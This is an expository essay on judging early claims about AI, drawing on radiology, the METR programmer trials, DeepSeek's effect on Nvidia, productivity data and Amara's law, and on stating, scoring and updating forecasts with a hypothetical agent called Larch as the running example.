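Only 6% of the people hold an extreme view, but 120 of the 174 posts in the feed (69%) express one. The most common opinion makes up half of all posts but only 6% of the feed. Although nobody lied or changed their mind, a reader would conclude that the public is bitterly divided over Larch, when most people found it unremarkable.

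In this example the feed is at least as balanced as the population, but that changes if the site learns what each reader likes. Suppose one reader tends to open negative posts, and the site triples the chance of showing them to her. She now sees 338 posts, 246 of them negative (73%), although only a quarter of the original posts were negative. A reader with the opposite taste would see mostly praise, and each could believe that public opinion agreed with them.

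Amateurs who give extreme verdicts also gain new followers, who then see their verdicts on the next release. After a few releases, the best-known amateurs are likely to be those who react strongly to everything. Their views are poor evidence of what laypeople think, and a bad prediction by one of them doesn't show that laypeople forecast badly.

A run of correct predictions can make an amateur famous too, even if they were only lucky. If 1,000 people answer five yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right. Those 31 will have an impressive record to show new followers, while the other 969 will have little reason to mention theirs. Each of the 31 still has only a 50% chance of getting a sixth question right. To find out whether such a person has skill, a reader should count only the predictions they have made since becoming famous.

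## Telling a capable system from a consequential one

People can judge a new system's abilities correctly and still be wrong about what it will change. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than they did. Software has become very good at reading many kinds of scan, yet American hospitals now offer more radiology training posts than ever. An ability affects jobs or output only after several further steps, any of which can fail or take years.

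### The steps from ability to effect

Even if Larch can reconcile a ledger with a missing invoice, the other things listed in the table have to happen before it changes what firms pay for accountants or how many they employ.

| Step | What it means for Larch | What can break or delay it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Larch reconciles a test ledger | It lacks the skill, or nobody has brought it out |
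| Reliability | It succeeds nearly every time, on any firm's books | Real ledgers are messier than test ledgers |
| Product | Firms can buy a version that works with their software | Regulation, insurance or price |
| Adoption | Bookkeepers use it for real accounts | Distrust, habit or lack of training |
| Reorganised work | Firms change who does what | People still have to check and approve everything |
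| Measurable effect | Costs, output or employment change | Extra demand for accounts, or a change too small to detect |

A system can do well in trials and be widely adopted without improving results in practice. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes early software for finding breast cancer in X-rays. In trials, radiologists who used it were more accurate than radiologists working alone. American regulators approved it in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of mammograms. Adoption was fast partly because the government paid radiologists an extra $7 for each mammogram they read with the software. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics with the software carried out 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

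The time spent checking a system's work can also erase its benefit. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that in OpenAI's own paper, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert had reviewed each answer and redone the bad ones. Even with a model that never made a mistake, the work could not have gone more than 3.6 times faster, because the expert would still have had to read every answer.

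Workers can save more time by checking less, but then more mistakes get through. Lijo suggests calculating how expensive a missed mistake would have to be to cancel out the benefit:

break-even cost of a mistake = time saved per task ÷ extra mistakes per task

If Larch saves 18 minutes per ledger but lets through three extra mistakes per hundred ledgers, it is worth using only if each missed mistake takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix. That may be true of a mislabelled expense but not of a wrong tax return. Two firms could therefore agree about what Larch can do and still make opposite decisions about buying it.

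### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made his remark on stage in front of other AI researchers. The economist Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed and that he himself found the argument compelling. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* gives a longer version, in which Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Hinton was slightly less sure when he spoke to Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, and added, "It might be ten years."

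Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the reading of images from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on AI but not on the need for radiologists, which also depends on what other work they do, who is liable for mistakes and how many scans doctors order.

Hinton's prediction was partly right. By his five-year deadline, software could beat radiologists at finding certain diseases in test images, but it couldn't do all their image reading. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, which detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for a single finding in a single type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to get through a day's work. Mousa reports that about 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. Their accuracy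 can also fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital.

Knowable Magazine judges him more generously, saying that radiologists now work alongside software that matches or exceeds their performance. It also explains why a hospital might want both. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines software that finds 95% of the nodules on a lung scan, while radiologists find 90%. If their errors were unrelated, the two together would miss only 0.5%. In practice, some nodules are hard for both to find, and radiologists sometimes drop a correct judgement because the software gives a different result, so the real benefit would be smaller.

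The advice has turned out much worse than the prediction. In March 2026, American programmes offered 1,478 training posts in diagnostic and interventional radiology, 5% more than the year before, though fewer people applied, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). Some of the growth was in interventional radiology, in which doctors use images to guide procedures. AuntMinnie reports that interventional posts starting in the second year after medical school rose by 12%, compared with 2% for diagnostic radiology. Mousa puts radiologists' average income in 2025 at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so the real increase was much smaller.

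It's harder to say how many radiologists there are. ASU's *Radiologists* gives about 32,450 American jobs, rising to 34,120 by 2035. workxyz's *Radiologists*, a careers page that cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives 26,290. These counts differ by more than three times the growth ASU expects, so training posts and pay are better evidence of demand than headcount.

Regulation and insurance explain part of what happened. American regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one, and some insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. The rest of a radiologist's job matters too. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If software did all of that work, each radiologist would have time for more patients:

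capacity per radiologist = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 1.56 times as many patients

Hospitals would therefore need fewer radiologists only if the number of patients having scans grew by less than 56%. Growth of 56% is quite possible. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists worked faster and doctors ordered more scans. Between 2000 and 2008, scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, although better scanners also contributed.

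The calculation depends heavily on the 36% figure. As one of Mousa's readers pointed out, many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. For someone who spends 80% of their time reading scans, the same formula gives a fivefold increase in capacity, and demand would be much less likely to keep up.

The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton later conceded he had focused too narrowly on image analysis. He still thinks he was right about the general direction. But American radiologists need about five years of training after medical school, so a doctor who ignored his advice and began training in 2016 would have qualified around his first deadline and entered a profession short of staff.

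Gans takes the survival of radiologists, who seemed especially exposed to AI, as a reason to worry less about other jobs. This inference is weaker than it looks, because regulators and insurers protected radiologists in ways that they don't protect programmers or translators. No such rules applied at Facebook and Instagram, where Mousa reports that machines make 94% and 98%, respectively, of the decisions on removing harmful posts.

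### METR's trials with programmers

Surprisingly, good software didn't reduce the number of jobs for radiologists. METR found a more basic problem in 2025, when a group of programmers couldn't tell whether AI was saving them time.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took two hours on average. Before starting each task, they estimated how long it would take with AI and without it. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for that task. If they could, they chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and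 reported how long each task took, including time spent on any corrections that reviewers asked for.

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more if they were accurate. The table converts everyone's answers into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
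| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Measured | 119 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They misjudged AI's effect even though they could tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated quite well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it).

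Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were also large and had unwritten rules that the AI didn't follow. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. They may also have kept using AI on unsuitable tasks because they expected it to help.

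The trial was small, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. Lijo gets a slowdown of 19% or 24% from the same data, depending on whether he averages proportional changes or compares total hours. The developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo shows that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks, so the trial doesn't show that AI slowed these developers down on most of them. Becker and colleagues also warned readers not to apply the result to beginners, small new projects or later models.

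METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time spent on tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The intervals around both estimates include zero (from 38% faster to 9% slower, and from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers the trial an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps, and thinks it probably underestimates the benefit.

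The main reason is that programmers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part because they might have to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI would save her 20% of her time. If she keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the saving on the remaining seven is only about 7%.

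METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people, and one developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Developers had trouble reporting their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

The 2025 result is therefore out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness to programmers, and nobody has a trustworthy replacement. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median answers about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference makes sense because a researcher may use AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a week, but without AI she would never have bothered to make it.

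Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, and only about 2% of recipients replied to METR's emails. The first trial's finding about self-reports still matters more than its 19% figure, because much of the early evidence about any new system is people's own estimates of how much time it saves them.

### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

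Investors can also be quick to infer a system's consequences from its abilities. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek had reported a computing cost of about $5.6 million for training V3, the model on which it built R1. On 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training and running AI, lost 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss by any company up to that point.

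Many investors had reasoned that if DeepSeek could build such a good model so cheaply, AI companies would need fewer chips. They were right that R1 was good, but the $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run. It left out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of turning V3 into R1. Even a correct figure would not have shown how many chips companies would buy, because that also depends on how much people use AI:

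spending on computing = computing per task × price of computing × number of tasks

If the computing needed for each task falls to a tenth, and people use AI for fifteen times as many tasks, spending rises by half. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and Mousa uses it to explain why faster scan reading led to more scans. R1 was also a reasoning model, a type that uses more computing for each answer than earlier chatbots did.

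Demand for Nvidia's chips kept growing. Its data-centre business brought in $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the fall and $51.2 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025. Its shares had passed their pre-fall price by the summer. The sales figures don't show why demand grew. Cheaper models may have encouraged more use, or the largest technology companies may have carried on with spending plans made before R1.

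Nvidia's shares could also have fallen 17% without investors being sure that demand would collapse. If investors saw a one-in-three chance that the company was worth half as much as they had thought, and no change otherwise, a fall of about 17% would have been right. People who announced that R1 had ended the need for huge data centres made a worse judgement than the investors.

### The missing economic effects

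By 2026, AI could do more than most forecasters had expected, but its effects were hard to see in output or employment figures. The writer Hanania thinks people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, so he is more puzzled that growth and job losses haven't appeared. A Business Standard column says AI is "over-promising and has under-arrived".

Low adoption explains much of the puzzle. The same column cites a global survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. At the end of 2025, Americans were using AI in 5.7% of their work hours. If AI raised their output in those hours by a quarter, total output would be about 1.4% higher. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT came out, that is about half a percentage point a year, which economists could easily mistake for ordinary variation in growth.

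Programming is a better place to look, because programmers adopted AI early. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to code). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions that people can use).

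The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the study didn't calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because they can't publish software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose 140%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 30% for releases, though the gap is still very large.

Demirer and colleagues think that the human steps hold up the rest. People still have to review code, test it and decide whether to publish it. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another, and estimate it at 0.25, meaning that extra AI-written code is a poor substitute for human work at the later steps. A simplified version of their model, with code and human work given equal weight, shows what this implies:

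output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. If code rises to 2.8 (an increase of 180%) and human work stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it to 1.26. On these assumptions, developers already have nearly all the benefit they can get from faster coding, and a further large gain would require speeding up the other steps.

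More software has not led to more use of software either. The study found more new apps in several of the largest app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four stores it examined. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no spare time for them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit, and it can't measure quality directly.

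One reading of this evidence is that the effects are delayed, as they were with electric motors in factories. At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor to suit the work. The equivalent in software would be for companies to reorganise how they review and release code, or use AI for those steps too. The effects on coding have grown with each generation of tools, which fits this reading.

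The other reading is that the effects will stay modest. Doctors still have to talk to patients, managers still have to agree on a plan, and customers have limited time to use new apps. If AI speeds up only the easy part of most jobs, the remaining parts will limit the gain however good the models get. Marcus, in *Promises are cheap*, cites a December index in which AI could complete only 2.5% of a set of online work tasks. That figure suggests that in many jobs the limit may still be the models' ability, in which case better models would help.

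The present figures fit both readings. Electric motors are also a convenient comparison, because we already know that they eventually transformed factories. Someone who believes in a delay should say which figure will change and by when, or no amount of disappointing data could count against the belief. A useful test would be whether software releases start to catch up with commits over the next few years. If agents take over reviewing and testing and releases still barely rise, the case for a delay will be much weaker.

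### Amara's law

People often settle the argument with Amara's law, the saying that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. They usually credit it to Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. But in 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider was already quoting a "modern maxim" that made a similar point about what people can achieve in one year and in five or ten.

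The first half of the saying describes Hinton's remark about radiologists and Musk's promise of a million robotaxis quite well. But many short-run forecasts of AI have been too cautious. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expected far too little progress on mathematics tests, and Coulom greatly overestimated how long Go would take. These forecasts were about ability, while the saying is about effects, but most LEAP forecasters also underestimated how much people would use AI at work by the end of 2025.

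The second half of the saying, that people underestimate long-run effects, has even less support. Most of the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 expected human-level machines within fifty years, so they overestimated the long run. Electricity and the internet fit the saying, but people choose those examples because the technologies succeeded. In the 1960s many people expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel, and none has carried passengers since Concorde retired in 2003.

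The saying also gives no dates. Ten years after Hinton's remark about radiologists, a believer can say that we are still in the short run, and could say the same in 2036. The saying is a reasonable warning against assuming that a technology will fail because it starts slowly, but a slow start isn't evidence that it will succeed either.

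## Stating a claim with a probability, a range and a date

Amara's law gives no date by which it could fail, so people can go on repeating it. Many remarks about new AI systems are just as hard to prove wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes an attempt to grade old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. One obstacle was that the forecasts were often too vague to grade. An early judgement is worth more if its author writes down what would settle it, how likely she thinks it is and when to check.

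### From a remark to a claim someone can settle

Suppose the professor who thought Larch showed that progress had stalled now says that "agents still can't do real work". A critic names a firm that uses Larch every day, and she answers that the firm's staff check everything it does. They could argue for years, because neither has said what an agent would have to do to prove her wrong. To settle the argument, she has to make six choices.

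| Part of the claim | What the remark left open | The professor's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and version | Larch, or any agent? | Any AI system that a small firm can buy |
| Harness | Which tools, how many attempts, what cost? | The seller's own harness, up to $20 a case, no human help |
| Task | An email, or a whole job? | Closing a small firm's monthly accounts, on 50 unpublished cases |
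| Success rate | Once, or nearly always? | At least 45 of the 50 without a serious error |
| Deadline | This month, or ever? | 31 December 2027 |
| Who decides | The seller, or the professor? | Two accountants who don't know who or what did the work |

She can then put the chance that some system will pass this test by the end of 2027 at 25%. Her original remark was about the present, so she also needs a claim about Larch itself, such as "Larch 1.0, in its maker's harness, closes fewer than 45 of the 50 sets today". Anyone who has the cases can check that claim in a week or two. She may well be right about Larch today but wrong in her forecast.

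The rule should also cover what happens if nobody runs the test. If that counts as a "no", the professor wins whenever people lose interest, so it is fairer to declare the claim void. Tests can also change, so the claim should name the test's version, as LEAP's rules did for FrontierMath.

A precise claim can miss what people care about. Closing 45 sets of accounts is real work in one sense, but it wouldn't show that any firm trusts the system or employs fewer bookkeepers. The professor would do better to write separate claims than to make one test cover everything. The second could be about how many firms use such systems and the third about bookkeepers' jobs, each with its own probability and a later deadline. AI forecasting systems can help with the drafting, since the newest ones formulate questions and put probabilities on the outcomes, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are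 betting on AI to predict the future*.

When the answer is a number, a range says more than a yes or no. Suppose the professor's 80% range for the best system's result is 25 to 48 sets out of 50. She is saying that there is a 10% chance of a result below 25 and a 10% chance of one above 48. If she gives many such ranges, about 80% of them should contain the answer. She could achieve that with absurdly wide ranges most of the time, so a fair score has to penalise width as well as misses. For 80% ranges, one standard rule is:

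range score = width + 10 × distance by which the answer falls outside

Lower scores are better, and the 10 is 2 divided by the 20% chance of a miss. If the best system closes 47 sets, the professor scores 23. A rival who said 38 to 44 scores 6 + 10 × 3 = 36, because the penalty for missing outweighs the benefit of his narrow range. Someone who said 40 to 48 would have beaten both with a score of 8.

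### A share of the panel is not a probability

Even professionals can lose track of what a question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report presented the experts' forecast of 23% for rapid AI progress as a probability. But the question, quoted in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), asked what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched what had happened.

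The report had mixed up three quantities. One is the chance that the events in the rapid scenario happen. Another is the chance that the rapid scenario fits better than the other two, which could be true even if several of those events never happened. The question asked for neither, but for a share of votes. The blogger titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, set out why a share of votes can't stand in for a probability. In symbols, with "rapid" meaning that the rapid scenario really is the best match:

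expected share = P(rapid) × share choosing it if rapid + P(not rapid) × share choosing it if not

One hypothetical expert thinks rapid progress has a 5% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and, because people disagree about such things, 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her answer is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%. A second expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance and expects the panel to judge more accurately, with 80% choosing "rapid" if it happens and only 4% if it doesn't. His answer is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%, which is also 23%. They give the same answer even though he thinks rapid progress is five times as likely as she does. Their answers would equal the probabilities they give rapid progress only if they expected the panel to be unanimous and correct.

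The institute quickly accepted the criticism about "best match", as the first critic recalls in a comment under titotal's post, and later corrected the other error. Letting the panel decide was a reasonable way to settle a question with no objective test. The institute could have avoided the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would choose "rapid", which is how it words its question about AGI. Another objection in the forum post is that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress. Someone who expected AI to stand still could only choose "slow", so the answers for "slow" are little help in estimating how many experts expected that.

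People confuse shares with probabilities in elections too. Just before Israel's election in October 2026, most polls gave the bloc led by Gadi Eisenkot 52 to 56 of the 120 seats in parliament (43% to 47%), while traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 52% chance of becoming prime minister, according to The Times of Israel's *As polls show deadlock, betting markets strongly favor Eisenkot to replace Netanyahu*. A candidate whose bloc has 45% of the seats may have almost any chance of forming a government, depending on who else will join him.

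### Calibration and two scoring rules

In symbols, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p she uses:

P(event happens, given that she said p) = p

A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose that five out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells you nothing about which five will happen. A second forecaster gives five of the events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. She gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of them happens. She is also calibrated, and her forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. Her average Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the first forecaster (lower is better).

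The Brier score is one of two common ways to grade a probability. The other is the logarithmic score:

Brier score = (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not

log score = ln(probability given to what happened)

A perfect forecast scores 0 on both, and log scores further below 0 are worse. The table scores forecasts of AI's gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad, using the Forecasting Research Institute's figures from the 2022 tournament and two invented forecasts for comparison.

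| Chance given to the gold-level result | Brier score | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (invented) | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.84 | −2.45 |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | −3.77 |
| 0.1% (invented) | 1.00 | −6.91 |

On the Brier score, the superforecasters did only a little worse than the experts, and someone who gave the result almost no chance did only a little worse than the superforecasters. The log score separates them more sharply because it depends on the ratio between forecasts. The experts had given the result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters, so their log scores differ by ln 3.7, or about 1.3. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset.

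Under both rules, if you believe an event has a 60% chance, you'll get the best score on average by saying 60%. Some other rules that look sensible reward exaggeration instead. In a Hebrew interview in Globes, *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, explained the Brier score as the plain distance from the outcome, so that a 60% forecast of something that happens is 40 points off. This is easier to follow, but it leaves out the squaring. Under the plain distance, someone who believes 60% and says so expects to miss by 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 points, but if she says 100% she expects to miss by only 40. With squaring, the honest answer has the better expected score, 0.24 compared with 0.40 for the exaggerated one.

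The Brier and log scores always rank forecasters in the same order on a single yes-or-no question, but they may rank them differently over several questions. Suppose three people each pick one probability and use it for all ten events in a set, nine of which happen.

| Forecaster | Probability each time | Average Brier score | Average log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 99% | 0.098 | −0.47 |
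| Timid | 70% | 0.130 | −0.44 |
| Calibrated | 90% | 0.090 | −0.33 |

The bold forecaster beats the timid one on the Brier score but loses on the log score. Nearly all of her log penalty comes from her single miss, where she had given a 1% chance to the outcome that occurred. The log score is therefore a better choice when people will rely on a claim that something is practically impossible, such as "this model can't help an attacker". For everyday predictions about releases and benchmarks, the Brier score is easier to explain and penalizes one freak result less heavily.

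### How little a short record proves

Ten graded predictions are too few to distinguish skill from luck reliably. A forecaster whose 80% claims come true 80% of the time will get six or fewer right out of ten about 12% of the time. An overconfident forecaster whose 80% claims come true only 60% of the time will get eight or more right about 17% of the time. A reader who trusted everyone with eight or more hits and dismissed everyone with six or fewer would make many mistakes of both kinds.

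A hundred claims, each given an 80% probability, are a much better test of calibration. A calibrated person should get between about 72 and 88 of them right 19 times out of 20. But someone whose true rate was 70% would often score in that range too.

Claims with probabilities near 0% or 100% reveal overconfidence faster than moderate ones. If a commentator gives each of ten developments a 3% chance, and the commentator is well calibrated, the chance that three or more happen is only about 0.3%. That figure assumes the developments are unrelated, which they seldom are in AI, so ten claims about next year's benchmark scores may provide little more information than two or three. Someone who wants to check her calibration should also make claims about laws, prices and company decisions, and keep a separate tally for each subject.

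### What a million forecasts show

Few individuals will ever have a long enough forecasting record, but crowds do. In October 2026, Gilead and his colleagues published a *PNAS* study of 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance. The forecasts covered twelve subjects over ten years and were made from a few hours to several years ahead.

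Overall, the crowds were very well calibrated. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the abstract's summary that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. NEWSru.co.il adds that this was already true after the first quarter of a contract's life, when most of the relevant information had yet to appear. Forecasts improved as the date approached, mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen.

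The crowds' probabilities were accurate on average but biased on some of the subjects people care about most. The crowds overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections. Security events priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time, according to Globes. Gilead told the newspaper that the crowds predicted war better than peace, and he suspects wishful thinking, even among people with money at stake.

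About 80% of the questions were on sport and economics, so the overall result mostly reflects those subjects. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more restrained and mentions the errors in "highly consequential areas".

The finding that crowds are too optimistic about technology may be compatible with the record on AI, where forecasters have mostly expected too little. Many technology questions are about whether a company will launch something by a certain date, and such launches often slip, as the robotaxis did. Crowds could therefore be too optimistic about deadlines even if they were too pessimistic about test scores. The overall bias for technology is a reason to lower the probability of "Larch 2 will be on sale by June" by a few percentage points, but not the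 probability of "some system will score 90% by June".

Applying the study's corrections mechanically would also be unwise. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which analysed Kalshi and Polymarket, found that political prices were often too close to 50%. This agrees with the *PNAS* result for likely events, since both imply that a political favourite priced at 80% wins more than 80% of the time. The two results may disagree for unlikely events, because prices too close to 50% overstate a long shot's chances, while a general underestimate would understate them. The size of the error also varied with how far away the event was and, at least on Kalshi, with trade size.

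A market price is also less reliable if only a few people set it. According to The Times of Israel, Moran Ofir and two colleagues found that one account held 18% of the money backing Benjamin Netanyahu in Polymarket's market on the next Israeli prime minister. In the same market, $3,200 from two new accounts briefly raised the odds of a tiny party's leader above those of an established politician. A market on an obscure AI benchmark could be at least as easy to move.

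### Changing a probability when evidence arrives

Writing down a probability before a release gives you a starting point to revise when new evidence arrives. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AI progress has slowed, which you define as time horizons taking more than 300 days to double over the coming year. If a company's new flagship model then disappoints almost everyone, you can ask how far that should move you from 20%.

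How much a disappointing launch should raise the probability that progress has slowed depends on how likely such a launch is if progress has slowed and if it hasn't. Suppose the probability of a slowdown was 20% before the launch. Suppose also that a disappointing launch has a 70% chance if progress has slowed and a 40% chance if it hasn't, since publicity raises expectations and launches go wrong for many reasons. In 100 such situations, progress has slowed in 20, and 14 of those bring a disappointing launch. It hasn't slowed in the other 80, but 32 of those bring one as well. Progress has therefore slowed in 14 of the 46 situations with a disappointing launch, or about 30%.

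Three weeks later, an independent tester finds that the model's time horizon is on the old trend. You had judged this 20% likely if progress had slowed and 60% likely if it hadn't. Bayes' rule gives the same kind of answer more quickly when written in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

| Evidence | Multiply the odds by | Odds that progress has slowed | Probability |
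| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Disappointing launch | 70 ÷ 40 | 7 to 16 | 30% |
| On-trend measurement | 20 ÷ 60 | 7 to 48 | 13% |

You end up less worried about a slowdown than you were before the launch. The measurement outweighed the disappointment because it was three times as likely without a slowdown as with one, while the disappointment was less than twice as likely with a slowdown as without. If the measurement were noisier, with a 40% chance of the same result in a slowdown and 60% otherwise, the final probability of a slowdown would be 23% and the two pieces of evidence would nearly cancel out. As with a baseline, it's best to choose these chances before seeing the result.

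The most tempting mistake is to count the same evidence more than once. Ten commentators who complain about one launch are mostly reacting to the same faults and to one another. If you multiplied the odds by 70 ÷ 40 for each of them, your estimate would rise from 20% to more than 98%. Later complaints should change your estimate only as far as they add information, such as a failure on a different kind of task.

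### Expiry dates

Evidence about "current AI" also goes out of date. Epoch AI found that the lead on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. A claim that "the best AI systems still can't" do something may therefore describe a model that is no longer the best by the time most people read it. The new leader is often only slightly better, so the claim may still be true, but someone has to check it against the new model.

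The claim "AI can't learn unfamiliar games" is about whatever systems exist when someone reads it, so a new system can make it false. It needs an expiry date, after which its author will no longer vouch for it without a new test, though it may still be true. A claim about a named version, such as GPT-5.5's score on ARC-AGI-3, doesn't need an expiry date because later systems don't affect it.

Trends can help you choose when to recheck a claim. Suppose a job takes a skilled person 16 hours and the best system has a 50% time horizon of four hours. You conclude that AI systems fail at jobs this long more often than not. The horizon has to double twice to reach 16 hours, which takes about 260 days at METR's 131-day doubling time and about 180 days at its 89-day one. If the true horizon is already eight hours, which is within METR's usual error, one doubling would be enough, and the claim could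 be wrong in as little as three months. So a cautious author would write "as of 1 March; check again by 1 June, or sooner if a new model takes a clear lead".

Claims about adoption usually last longer. A figure for how many firms use AI agents may stay accurate until the next annual survey, because firms change their routines more slowly than AI developers release models.

### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

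You can round a probability in the middle of the scale to the nearest 5 or 10 points and lose almost no accuracy. If the right probability is 37% and you say 40%, your Brier score gets worse by only 0.0009 on average. Many people are suspicious of a statement like "there is a 37% chance that agents will do my job by 2029" because nobody has measured the 37% or could say why it isn't 34% or 41%. That is a good reason to doubt the last digit, but a weaker reason to reject the estimate as a whole.

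Rounding matters when a probability is near 0% or 100%. A 3% chance is three times as large as a 1% chance, though both sound "very unlikely", and anyone who rounds either down to zero is claiming a certainty that nobody has. For rare events, "1 in 100" or "1 in 30" is clearer.

If a columnist writes that Larch "could well" replace bookkeepers, one reader may understand 30% and another 80%, and the columnist can later side with whichever reader was right. A rough number at least lets readers see that they disagree. It can also be informative. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that thousands of people predicted hundreds of events in a three-year tournament, and that their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. But the organisers had designed the questions and the teamwork to improve the forecasts, and forecasts of AI progress have been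 much worse. A number from an AI commentator with no track record deserves less trust than one from that tournament, however carefully she chose it.

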